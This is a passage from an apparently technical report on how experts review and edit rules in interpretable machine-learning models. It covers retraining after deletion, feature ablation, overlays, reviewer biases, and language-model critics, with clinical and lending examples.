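Besides disagreement, a reviewer can sort rules by their influence on decisions, by coverage (the number of cases they apply to), or by instability (how much their results change between hospitals, branches or years). Each ordering can leave a different kind of bad rule near the bottom of the list.

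| Order | Rules at the top | A bad rule that could end up near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Experts and records differ most | A postcode rule that lenders also believe |
| Influence | The rule changes scores most | A rule with a small effect that is still illegal |
| Coverage | The rule applies to the most cases | A dangerous rule about a rare disease |
| Instability | The result varies most between data sources | The asthma rule, if every hospital treats asthmatics aggressively |

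Disagreement is the only one of these orders that the studies described here tested for its effect on a model's accuracy. Gennatas et al. and Digitale et al. both found that removing rules in this order improved accuracy on data that differed from the training set. However, they compared the results only with the full set of rules and did not try removing rules in a different order. Their results therefore support using disagreement but don't show that it is better than the alternatives.

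RulesLearner can also sort rules by their fit to the training data, but this may be a poor guide. In the contract study, the rules that a program selected this way scored 0.41, well below the 0.67 for the full set.

Sometimes the same rule is both unstable and disputed by clinicians. The most disputed rule in the study by Digitale and colleagues covered certain children who had had a breathing tube for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of them came off the ventilator successfully in the following 12 hours, so the rule ranked 1st out of 46 for low chance of success, whereas the clinicians' ratings put it 43rd. The success rate was 20% among children at the same hospital who were held out of the training data, and 40% at the second hospital. A computer could have flagged this rule without clinicians, but only with data from outside the training set.

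Differences between data sources can also be due to chance, particularly for rules with low coverage. If a rule covers 25 patients at each of two hospitals and the true death rate is 20% at both, the recorded rates will typically differ by around 11 percentage points. With 2,500 patients at each, they will differ by around 1 point. A reviewer should therefore look at coverage and instability together. Reviewers may overlook coverage, because *Editable Machine Learning Models?* cites an earlier experiment in which people who saw both a rule's confidence and its support almost ignored the support.

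The orders also differ in how much expert time they require. A computer can calculate influence, coverage and instability for thousands of rules, but experts must rate every rule before disagreement can be calculated. For a large network, it would make sense to use the computer's measures to choose a few hundred rules for rating, and then investigate those with the largest gaps. Reviewers should also rate a random sample of the remaining rules, in case those measures don't detect a common problem. If 5% of the remaining rules are bad, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad rule.

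## What happens to the model after an association is removed?

The effect of deleting a rule depends on which other facts the model can use and whether someone retrains it. The model may stop using the association, but if correlated facts remain, retraining may recover the same information from them. If the model relied heavily on the deleted rule, it may no longer be accurate enough.

### Deleting a rule with and without retraining

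In the earlier lending example, the model used district and school to reproduce biased past approvals, which left a gap of 15.9 points between the groups' average scores. Living in the north and attending group A's usual type of school each add about 13.2 points to an applicant's score, and each is 60 percentage points more common in group A. Each therefore accounts for 0.6 × 13.2, or about 7.9 points, of the gap.

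If the reviewer deletes the district and changes nothing else, the gap falls to 7.9 points. If the lender then retrains the model on the same approvals, the school's effect rises from 13.2 to 18 points, because school is now the only clue to an applicant's group. The gap rises to 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 points, so retraining reverses more than a third of the reduction.

Skipping the retraining has a different drawback, which is that training had set the remaining weights to work alongside the deleted one. In Straub's network, the two weights in a rule must add up to 1, so deleting one input passes its weight to the other. In the earlier loan network, deleting the postcode would raise the influence of income and debt from 0.3 to 0.5 each, and the applicant's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.60. The bank chose its approval threshold of 0.65 for the old scores and would need to look at it again. (The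 2015 pneumonia model avoided this problem because each of its terms averaged zero.)

The reviewer can also hold a weight at a fixed value while the others retrain. Fixing it at zero has the same effect as deletion. Fixing it at another value lets an expert reverse a link, as Caruana and colleagues suggested for asthma. Straub's training formula adjusts every rule that contributes to the target, so his software would need an extra option for this. A fixed weight blocks only one path, so retraining could still shift the district's influence to the school in the lender's model.

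An overlay leaves the model alone and corrects its output with a separate rule.

| Edit | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Its contribution disappears | The model loses accuracy it needed |
| Delete the rule and retrain | The other weights adjust | Correlated facts take over |
| Fix a weight and retrain | The other weights adjust around it | Correlated facts take over, or the chosen value is wrong |
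| Add an overlay | The output changes for certain cases | The association still affects all other cases |

### Why deletion was not enough for the bird classifier

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compares several of these edits on image classifiers. Its concept bottleneck models learn concepts without labels, so some concepts describe the wrong thing. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the background usually matches the bird, and the models learn concepts such as "beach" and "forest".

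Six people reviewed two kinds of model on two datasets and marked the concepts that seemed spurious. PIP-Net represents its 100 to 200 concepts as patches of training images, while Post-hoc CBM has only about 10 to 30, each named in words. The researchers then measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and another attribute, such as background, where the model does worst.

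| Worst-group accuracy (%) | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Deleted, then steered retraining | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that Post-hoc CBM, with so few concepts, had relied on the backgrounds and made little use of the birds, so deletion left it with little useful information. The damage was greater on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where a language model replaced the reviewer. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9% after deletion, and ordinary retraining raised it to 79.9%.

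After "forest" and "tree" were deleted, ordinary retraining on the same biased photographs left the Post-hoc CBM with "bamboo" among its top five concepts for landbirds. For waterbirds, it lost "lake" and "harbor" but gained "water". Deleted concepts can also leave traces in the remaining ones through concept leakage.

To steer the retraining, Enouen and Galhotra put the deleted concepts to a new use. Their program, CBDebug, first scores every training image on those concepts, which shows it which birds appear on a beach or in a forest. It then makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, so that background and bird are unrelated, and trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled data from the real data. If the classifier gives image i a probability ηᵢ of coming from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

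uᵢ = ηᵢ / (1 − ηᵢ).

Suppose a dataset has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, with 95% of each on the matching background. It has 475 waterbirds on water, while the shuffled data would have about 250. An ideal classifier gives these images η = 250 / (250 + 475), or 0.345, and a weight of 0.53. For the 25 waterbirds on land, η is 250 / 275, or 0.909, and the weight is 10. After weighting, each combination of bird and background has a total weight of 250, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

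A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images that fit the bias and keeps their labels the same. For example, it blends bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

Steered retraining beat the other three versions in all four comparisons, though the results varied a lot. The 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six reviewers' sessions. Reweighting without the altered images scored slightly higher there, at 55.6%. On CelebA, steered retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

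The method also needs some counterexamples. If every waterbird were on water, no weighting could balance the data.

### A rejected variable and its near-copy

Correlated facts also replaced removed ones in a small pilot on intensive-care patients, this time with readable rules. Yang (2024), in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, used records from Leiden University Medical Center to predict whether patients who leave intensive care will return within seven days, as about 7% do. The program learned five rules from 9,737 patients, with 550 variables to choose from, and was tested on another 2,435 patients.

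One expert from the hospital reviewed the rules and could give feedback only in the form "remove this rule because these variables are irrelevant". Yang restricted the format so that the program could act on the feedback in a way that doctors could follow. The expert could not write a replacement rule, because Yang wanted to prevent arbitrary edits and keep the rules based mainly on the data.

When the expert rejects a rule, the program deletes it and recalculates the risk for the patients the rule covered. Patients not covered by any other rule join the group with no rule. The program then searches for the best new rule that doesn't use the rejected variable. It leaves the other rules unchanged, which is possible because they have no order. In an ordered list, deleting one rule could change which rule decides many other cases.

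The expert objected to two rules, and the program replaced each of them separately.

| Rejected rule | Replacement |
|---|---|
| At least two platelet tests in the first 24 hours, low urea, a particular specialty: 1.9% return (3,922 patients) | At least two white-cell tests in the first 24 hours, low urea, the same specialty: 1.9% return (3,958 patients) |
| High white-cell count near discharge: 16.2% return (464 patients) | No test for C-reactive protein near discharge: 3.0% return (839 patients) |

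The AUC was 0.705 before the edits, 0.706 after the first replacement and 0.704 after the second. Yang concludes that the model can use an expert's feedback without losing accuracy, and calls the similarity between the first pair of rules a coincidence. The similarity seems more likely to be the usual result of searching hundreds of correlated variables. Laboratories often count platelets and white cells in the same blood sample, so the number of platelet tests and the number of white-cell tests may be almost interchangeable. If the expert thought the number of platelet tests had no clinical meaning, the same objection applies to the number of white-cell tests.

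The second replacement resembles the missing blood-urea test in the pneumonia data, since doctors may skip the protein test for patients who look well. Yang does not report asking the expert about either replacement. Feedback would be more useful if the expert could reject a whole family of variables, such as every count of how often staff ran a test, and review each new rule.

### Switching off features inside a language model

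Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried removing associations from a language model, which has no readable rules. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. A person can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

To test a method called SHIFT, researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers found 67 features that affected the classifier's decisions, inspected each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote words associated with women. They switched off those 55,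 then tried retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies.

The test set in *Sparse Feature Circuits* had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy here is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the two are unrelated.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
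| 55 features off, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers' choices worked at least as well as an automatic selection that used gender labels from the balanced data. Retraining helped too. It didn't bring gender back the way it brought back the bird backgrounds, probably because the researchers had switched off almost every feature that carried gender, while the bird classifier still had "bamboo" and "water" available.

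Later work makes the result look less impressive. *Sparse Feature Circuits* presents SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals that nobody knew about beforehand. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the Bias in Bios dataset is too simple to test this. Switching off only the 10 features closest to the input words gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts, with no features switched off, gave 93.7% and 89.2% when the classifier used an earlier layer of the model. Someone who suspected gender bias could therefore have fixed this classifier by deleting a list of words. The post concludes that SHIFT needs a harder test, not that it is a bad method.

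Better autoencoders can improve the deletion. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for rare concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, with features chosen using balanced data instead of human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) also automated the choice, using a language model to filter for features that make sense. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81. These automated methods mainly test how cleanly an autoencoder separates two concepts, so they are weak evidence that a person can pick out the right features.

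### Laying a rule over the model

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) presents an overlay for organisations whose policies change faster than they can collect new training data. In the paper's example, a lender approves applicants over 30 who have a master's degree and an income above 50,000, then lowers the age limit to 26. A model trained on the old decisions may still reject a 28-year-old.

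The system explains each prediction with a rule, lets the user add, delete or change a condition, and stores both the original and edited rules. For example, if the user changes an age limit and a later applicant's age falls between the old and new limits, the system moves the age to the other side of the old limit, say to 31, and runs the model again. In the soft version, the applicant gets the model's new answer, which could still be a rejection for some other reason. In the hard version, the applicant gets the answer in the user's rule whatever the model predicts, which suits legal requirements.

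Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four standard datasets with a simulated user. The corrections came from a rule learner that had seen all of the data, apparently including the test cases, so they were probably better than a real user's. The soft version improved accuracy between rounds of retraining and beat the hard version in most cases. On tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the answer, the hard version did best.

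In another experiment, the model under the overlay was trained on only 2% of the data and never retrained. A competing model, retrained repeatedly on small batches of newly labelled cases, soon overtook the soft overlay but not the hard one. A soft overlay depends on the model for its second answer, so it helps little when the model is very poor.

None of these experiments involved a spurious association, but an overlay could work well when the association endangers a group that a rule can define. A hospital could add a hard rule requiring every pneumonia patient with asthma to see a specialist before going home. In the system of Daly and colleagues, that rule would still apply after the model was retrained. A postcode is harder to handle this way because it shifts every applicant's score. The overlay could give all applicants the same postcode before running the model, but that amounts to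 deletion without retraining.

### Previewing an edit

An overlay rule can affect cases that its writer never thought about. *RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026) describes a system that estimates a rule's effect before the user commits to it. The system helps therapists judge how well a stroke survivor raises a hand to the mouth. A neural network and three simple rules each rate the movement, and the system averages their probabilities. Each rule compares one measurement with two thresholds. Users can select rules and move the thresholds, but the network does not change.

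When a user proposes an edit, the system recalculates the ratings on held-out cases and shows the projected change in performance. A fuller preview adds a map that places similar cases close together and shows how the cases and the centre of each rating class would move. Nine rehabilitation therapists and twelve less experienced participants, many of them students, made six rule edits with each preview.

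| Average change in performance | Performance figures only | Figures and map |
|---|---|---|
| Edits applied to the same patient | +11.5% | +36.4% |
| Edits applied across patients | +2.4% | −5.1% |

Both previews included the performance figures, so the study measures only what the map added, not whether a preview is better than no preview. The gains for individual patients may also be unusually large, because participants edited cases where they disagreed with the network or where it was wrong.

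The results across patients are more relevant to a reviewer whose edit will apply to everyone. In those results, the fuller preview led both therapists and novices to make worse edits, probably because they used the map to fit their rules more closely to one patient. A preview for a bank's reviewer should therefore show the effect on other groups of applicants at least as prominently as the effect on the case that prompted the edit.

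The rules were also useful as warnings. When the system flagged contradictions between the rules and the network, participants' final ratings were right 82.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% when they saw only the network's output and its explanation.

### Editing rules extracted from a neural network

Many tools extract readable rules from a neural network. If a reviewer deletes one of these rules, no prediction changes, because the network still makes the decisions. The edit takes effect only if the rules replace the network or someone builds them back into it.

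Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, took the second approach. They trained a neural network on medical data, trained a decision tree to imitate it, and turned each path through the tree into a rule. They then compiled the rules into a new network that can use only those rules, so a deleted rule can no longer affect its predictions.

The new network is a different model, however, so it matters how closely it matches the old one. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases on which the two give the same answer. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report a figure for it. On breast tumours, the original network was 94% accurate and its 14 extracted rules were 89% accurate. With only two possible answers, the network and the rules must disagree on at least 5% of cases and could disagree on up to 17%, the sum of their error rates (6% and 11%). For diabetes,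 with accuracies of 77% and 72%, they could disagree on up to 51%.

Even rules with high fidelity can miss a spurious association. If the association changes the network's answer in 2% of cases, the extracted rules can leave it out completely and still have a fidelity of 98%. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the rules has therefore checked only the new network, and the old one may still contain the association. Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules had the same weakness, since they rarely reproduced the network's mistakes.

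Alsowail and colleagues also measured what each tumour rule contributed by deleting the 14 rules one at a time, in pairs and in threes, which took 469 experiments. Deleting the main rule for benign tumours reduced accuracy from 89% to 36%. Deleting any one of eight other rules made almost no difference, and deleting a group of three raised accuracy to 92%.

The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 171 patients. If so, deleting those three rules individually corrected the predictions for one, two and three patients respectively, so part of the gain could easily be luck. No doctor helped select these rules. Ranking rules by their effect on accuracy would have kept the asthma rule, because it was accurate on the hospital's own records.

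### Checks after an edit

The reviewer should read the model again after any retraining and compare it with the version from before the edit. Rules that are new or have gained weight are the most likely substitutes for the removed association. In the Leiden pilot, this check would have taken a minute and revealed the white-cell tests.

Substitutes can also spread across many small weights, where a reviewer won't find them by reading. The reviewer can then test whether the output still varies with the deleted fact, as Marks and colleagues did with gender. A bank, for example, could compare the scores of northern and southern applicants with similar finances.

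Accuracy on ordinary held-back cases is less useful. A large fall suggests that the deleted rule carried information the model needed, and the reviewer should find out which cases got worse. No change is ambiguous, because the rule may have been redundant or a near-copy may have replaced it.

The most informative test uses data in which the spurious link is broken, such as waterbirds on land or male nurses. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores a deletion on such data as

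S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the accuracy before the deletion, A_abl is the accuracy after it, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a model trained without the spurious link. For the biographies, the formula gives SHIFT a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) interprets a high score as a sign that an unwanted attribute can be removed without damaging the intended one.

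But an average can hide a group on which the model still does badly. The features that people chose and those chosen using gender labels both score 0.86, but their worst-group accuracies were 76.0% and 62.9%. The reviewer should check accuracy separately for each group, with enough cases in each. With only 50 waterbirds on land and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. It also helps to repeat the retraining from several random starting points, given how much Enouen and Galhotra's results varied. The reviewer should keep the cases used for this check out of both the retraining and the choice of edits, or they will no longer be an independent test.

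A bank may find such cases at another branch or among applicants who don't fit the usual pattern, but a hospital that always gives asthmatics intensive care has none. The hospital can confirm that asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, but until it has evidence from elsewhere, it would be safer to keep a hard rule that sends these patients to a specialist.

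## How reliable is the expert's judgement?

Every edit starts with a person recognising that a rule is wrong, which requires reading the rule correctly and having an accurate belief to compare it with. Most studies of how well people do this used students, online workers or software developers, so they give only indirect evidence about doctors or lenders.

### Misreading a readable rule

People can usually work out what a simple rule does. *AIMEE* (2023) describes a tool that uses rules to show AI developers how a model makes decisions and to let them change it. The 23 participants in its two user studies interpreted the rules correctly. A reviewer has to do more than interpret rules, though. Someone without medical training could correctly interpret the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia and see no reason to object.

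Other mistakes are harder to notice. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) lists 20 biases and related effects that could distort how people judge learned rules. Five have clear experimental results and are obviously relevant to expert review.

| Bias | Experimental result | Possible effect on a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Taking "and" to mean "or" | About a quarter of people shaded a diagram as if "A and B" included everyone in either group | Thinks each added condition makes a rule cover more cases |
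| Ignoring sample size | Only 22% saw that a small hospital is likelier than a large one to have days when over 60% of newborns are boys | Trusts 9 out of 10 as much as 900 out of 1,000 |
| Reversing a probability | About half of the participants mostly gave estimates that matched the reverse probability | Confuses how many sick people have a symptom with how many people with the symptom are sick |
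| Believing repeated statements | True and false statements both seemed more valid when people met them again | Accepts a pattern because it appears in many overlapping rules |
| Favouring what comes first | 48% would buy a product when its description came first, and 22% when its price did | Gives the rules at the top of the list too much credit |

In the earlier clinic example, a reviewer who reversed the probability would think that 80% of patients with the cough have pneumonia, when only 14% do.

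Expertise gives limited protection against errors of judgement. Kliegr and colleagues cite studies in which experts and people with statistical training made some of the same mistakes as other people. They also describe a sports-betting experiment in which people who knew the players' names gave less weight to the statistics. An expert needs readable fact names to judge a rule at all, but familiar names may similarly lead the expert to give less weight to the rule's statistics.

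Most of these experiments used general puzzles or everyday choices. Kliegr and colleagues say they relied mainly on their own experience in machine learning to link the results to learned rules, and that these links still need testing.

### How an extra condition makes a rule more convincing

Suppose a bank has records of 2,000 past borrowers. One learned rule predicts that people with a steady job will repay. It covers 1,000 borrowers, of whom 850 (85%) repaid. A longer version adds "and has a savings account". It covers 300 borrowers, of whom 258 (86%) repaid.

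The longer rule describes a reliable borrower more fully, so a lender may find it more convincing. But the 700 people it leaves out repaid almost as often (592, or 85%), so the savings account adds almost nothing. A lender who reads "and" as "or" will also misjudge how many people the rule covers. If 500 borrowers have a savings account, 1,200 have a steady job, a savings account or both. The lender would think the extra condition had widened the rule from 1,000 people to 1,200, when it had narrowed it to 300.

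The best-known experiment on this kind of mistake is by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people (85%) chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, adding a condition to a rule can't increase the number of cases it covers, but it can make the rule more accurate. Preferring the longer rule is therefore a mistake only if the added condition doesn't improve accuracy enough to justify including it.

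A high percentage from a few cases can also mislead. Kliegr and colleagues compare two invented rules for predicting well-rated films. One is right for 80 of 100 English-language films, and the other for 9 of 10 films by a particular director. The 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87% for the first rule and 60% to 98% for the second, so the data don't show which is better. People tend to be most overconfident about evidence that looks strong but comes from few cases. Rule-learning programs tend to overrate such evidence too, so Kliegr and colleagues warn that adding a human reviewer may not correct the problem. They recommend showing counts and intervals as well as percentages.

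An expert may find a false rule convincing or a true one unconvincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives examples of learned rules that separate cities with a high quality of life from the rest. People gave high ratings to a rule about having hosted the Summer Olympics and low ratings to one about having at least one music record made there and at least 22 companies, although it also fitted the data well. A low rating gives a reviewer reason to investigate a rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is false.

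### Readable models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing inside a model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. The model used either two facts or eight, and only some participants could see the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

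In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked through ten ordinary test apartments and then two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output. But people who could see the weights were less likely than those who couldn't to correct the two bad prices. A repeat of the experiment with prices closer to the US median gave very similar results.

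The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In another experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. This result is stronger because it comes from comparing groups within the same experiment.

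The participants were not property experts, and they judged individual prices rather than whether a weight was wrong. A reviewer who reads rules before deployment, by contrast, may not see any unusual case that would reveal a fault. A bank could therefore show its reviewers some unusual applicants along with the rules, such as a person with large savings and no job, and ask what the decision should be.

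### When people prefer their own logic

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, studied what people do when they can change the rules. Their system, CoExplain, displays a neural network's reasoning as a decision tree, turns the user's edits back into a network, and can suggest improvements. In a preliminary study without these suggestions, 14 university students wrote rules to predict income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers also gave them more accurate guideline rules, but most students preferred rules that reflected their own logic. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

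People may do this because they reject associations that are true but surprising. In the main study, a participant complained that extra bedrooms lowered a house's predicted price "when logically it should be high". But the last condition in a decision tree applies only to houses that have met the earlier ones. If those conditions had already restricted living area to a narrow range, more bedrooms would mean smaller rooms, and a lower price would make sense.

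People may also know something that the data do not show. A doctor who rejects the asthma rule is right to prefer her own logic, even though the rule scores better on the hospital's records. In the intensive-care study by Gennatas and colleagues, some of the largest disagreements came from the clinicians' mistakes and others from faults in the data. Either kind of error could explain the students' preference, because their rules were not tested on data in which a misleading pattern had changed.

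A reviewer can often find out which explanation is right by turning the objection into a prediction. If smaller rooms explain the lower price, the effect of extra bedrooms should shrink among houses with rooms of similar size. If intensive care explains the low death rate among asthmatics, those who received ordinary care should have died more often. An objection that leads to no such prediction is much harder to check.

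In the main study, 43 students worked on the same three tasks. Some could only read the rules, some could edit them, and some could edit them with CoExplain's suggestions. To create a conflict, the researchers trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule learned from another part with different patterns.

| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
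| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Accuracy on cases like the model's training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on cases that the guideline came from | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the model's rules into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing made the model more accurate where the participants' knowledge applied and less accurate where it did not, although the overall difference in accuracy on the guideline cases was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied that knowledge themselves, so the study shows that people can put their beliefs into a model, and an expert could add an outdated belief as efficiently as a correct one.

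Participants who edited the rules also understood the model better. In the heart disease task, those who edited alone predicted 89.2% of the model's decisions before seeing the explanation, compared with 60.5% for those who could only read the rules. But the editors had partly written the model they were predicting, and people can know their own rules well even when those rules are wrong.

The participants with suggestions may have had the opposite problem. They accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, and one let the system replace his whole structure because he thought "the AI will just give me a better one". If a bank's expert reviewer worked like this, their approval would reflect little of their own judgement.

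### Experts who disagree, and experts who are wrong together

The result of a review can depend heavily on who does it. In the contract study by Yang and colleagues, the best reviewer's rules scored five times as high as the weakest reviewer's.

Disagreement between experts can reveal that a rule is missing a condition. For example, a lender in a farming area may see irregular income as normal, while a lender in a city sees it as a warning. If both are right about their local borrowers, the bank should make the rule depend on the applicant's occupation instead of having the lenders vote.

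Problems are harder to notice when experts agree. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, and many believed these drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

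In a rule network, the doctors' reasoning would be a chain from "takes the drug" to "fewer irregular beats" to "lower risk of death". A heart specialist reviewing the network before the trial could easily have approved both links, or added them if they were missing. The first link was correct, since the trial admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drug had already suppressed. The second would have predicted deaths well in ordinary records, because patients with fewer irregular beats died less often. But reducing irregular beats with the drugs did not save lives, and patients who took them died more often than those who did not.

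Reviewers should therefore record what supports each causal rule. A rule backed by a randomised trial deserves more confidence than one backed only by a plausible mechanism and general agreement. This record is especially important for rules the reviewer adds, because a learned rule at least had to fit past cases.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The simplest safeguard is to have reviewers make a judgement before they see the model's answer. The apartment experiments give this some support, and the clinicians who rated rules in the hospital studies worked this way. But this can't correct a false belief that reviewers already hold.

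Having several reviewers also helps if they work independently. Suppose five of a model's 100 rules are false, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing a false rule and a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one.

| When the hospital investigates a rule | False rules investigated, out of 5 | Good rules investigated, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects (only one reviews) | 3.5 | 19 |
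| Any of three reviewers objects | 4.9 | 46 |
| At least two of three object | 3.9 | 10 |

If a missed false rule could kill someone, the extra investigations are probably worth the time. If the hospital plans to delete rules without investigating them, it should require at least two objections before deleting one, though it would still delete more good rules than false ones.

These figures assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Three heart specialists who had all learned to suppress irregular beats would probably have approved the same false rule. A reviewer from another background, such as a statistician who knows the trials, might help more than a fourth specialist would.

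The evidence that writing down reasons reduces bias is mixed. Kliegr and colleagues describe a study in which taking notes and considering the opposite view reduced the influence of first impressions equally well, and both worked better than teaching people about the bias. In another study, people searching for health information marked each document as evidence for or against a claim, but the order of the documents still influenced them. Reshuffling some of the documents removed the effect. In a third study, 27.5% of people told to look for evidence on both sides argued one-sidedly, compared with 50% of those not told to.

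Reviewers should therefore record on the review form the best reason to keep each rule and the best reason to remove it, and each reviewer should see the rules in a different order. Writing the reasons down also lets a colleague check them.

Planting false rules in the network could measure how well a reviewer detects false rules that were learned from the data. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* used a related check on its online participants. Some test questions showed two rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, so a careful reader should have had no preference. Only people who got at least 70% of these questions right could take part. This measures attention, but a reviewer's test should also measure knowledge.

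For example, a hospital could mix 20 false rules into the learned ones. If the reviewer rejects 14 of them, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. If the reviewer also rejects seven learned rules that later prove false, the estimated number of false learned rules is

7 / 0.7 = 10,

which means that about three remain. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight.

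The estimate is only useful if the planted rules are as hard to spot as the flawed rules the model learned. Any doctor would reject a rule that very low blood pressure is safe, so planting it would make the reviewer look too good. A better choice would, like the asthma rule, fit the records because of how doctors treated the patients. The hospital also needs a reliable list of the planted rules so that it can remove them all before using the model.

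### Can a language model take the reviewer's place?

A language model could read thousands of rules that no expert has time for. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules and criticises them. In the main test, the rules had to find personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A typical rule matches a title such as "Mrs" followed by a capitalised name.

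The system tests the rules on held-back text and prompts the language model to repair the failures. It keeps a repair only if the overall score doesn't fall or the rules become more precise. An optional coordinator, also a language model, selects what to work on next. It periodically runs a critic, which comments on individual rules through the same channel a human reviewer would use, and an audit, which merges or removes redundant rules.

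| Version | F1 for items with a regular format, such as dates | F1 for names, places and similar items | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordinator | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| Coordinator, three rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| Coordinator, eight rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

These scores come from single runs, and Kovács and colleagues found that repeated runs varied by about 3 points even on the regular items, so it is unclear whether the coordinator improved accuracy. The coordinator also had other tasks, so the critic's effect cannot be isolated. The coordinator's clearest benefit was a much shorter list of rules, which a person could review more easily.

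The researchers then read the learned rules themselves and wrote one sentence of criticism for each of three faults. One rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. A 92-second repair raised the F1 score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. The other two categories they criticised gained 3.4 and 0.6 points, while one they had not criticised lost 2.7. The faulty rule had been right both times it matched the held-back text, so its perfect score did not reveal the fault. The main setup included the critic, which had apparently either missed the fault or not had a chance to comment on it.

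Scores on separate test text confirmed this repair, because the old rule had matched case numbers there. But a similar check on a hospital's own records could block a repair of the asthma rule, because the repair would make predictions on those records worse. Someone must be able to overrule the score, whether the critic is a person or a language model.

A language model may be able to flag a rule that contradicts the medical literature, but it may also repeat the literature's errors. It might have done so with the heart drugs if it had been trained only on texts written before the trial. If the same model drafted the rules, it may miss its own mistakes when it reviews them. The asthma rule would be a poor test of a language model, because the case is famous and probably appears in its training data. A hospital could instead give its doctors and the model the same planted rules, based on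 unpublished records, and compare which ones each misses.

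## What does the review add to explainability and defensibility?

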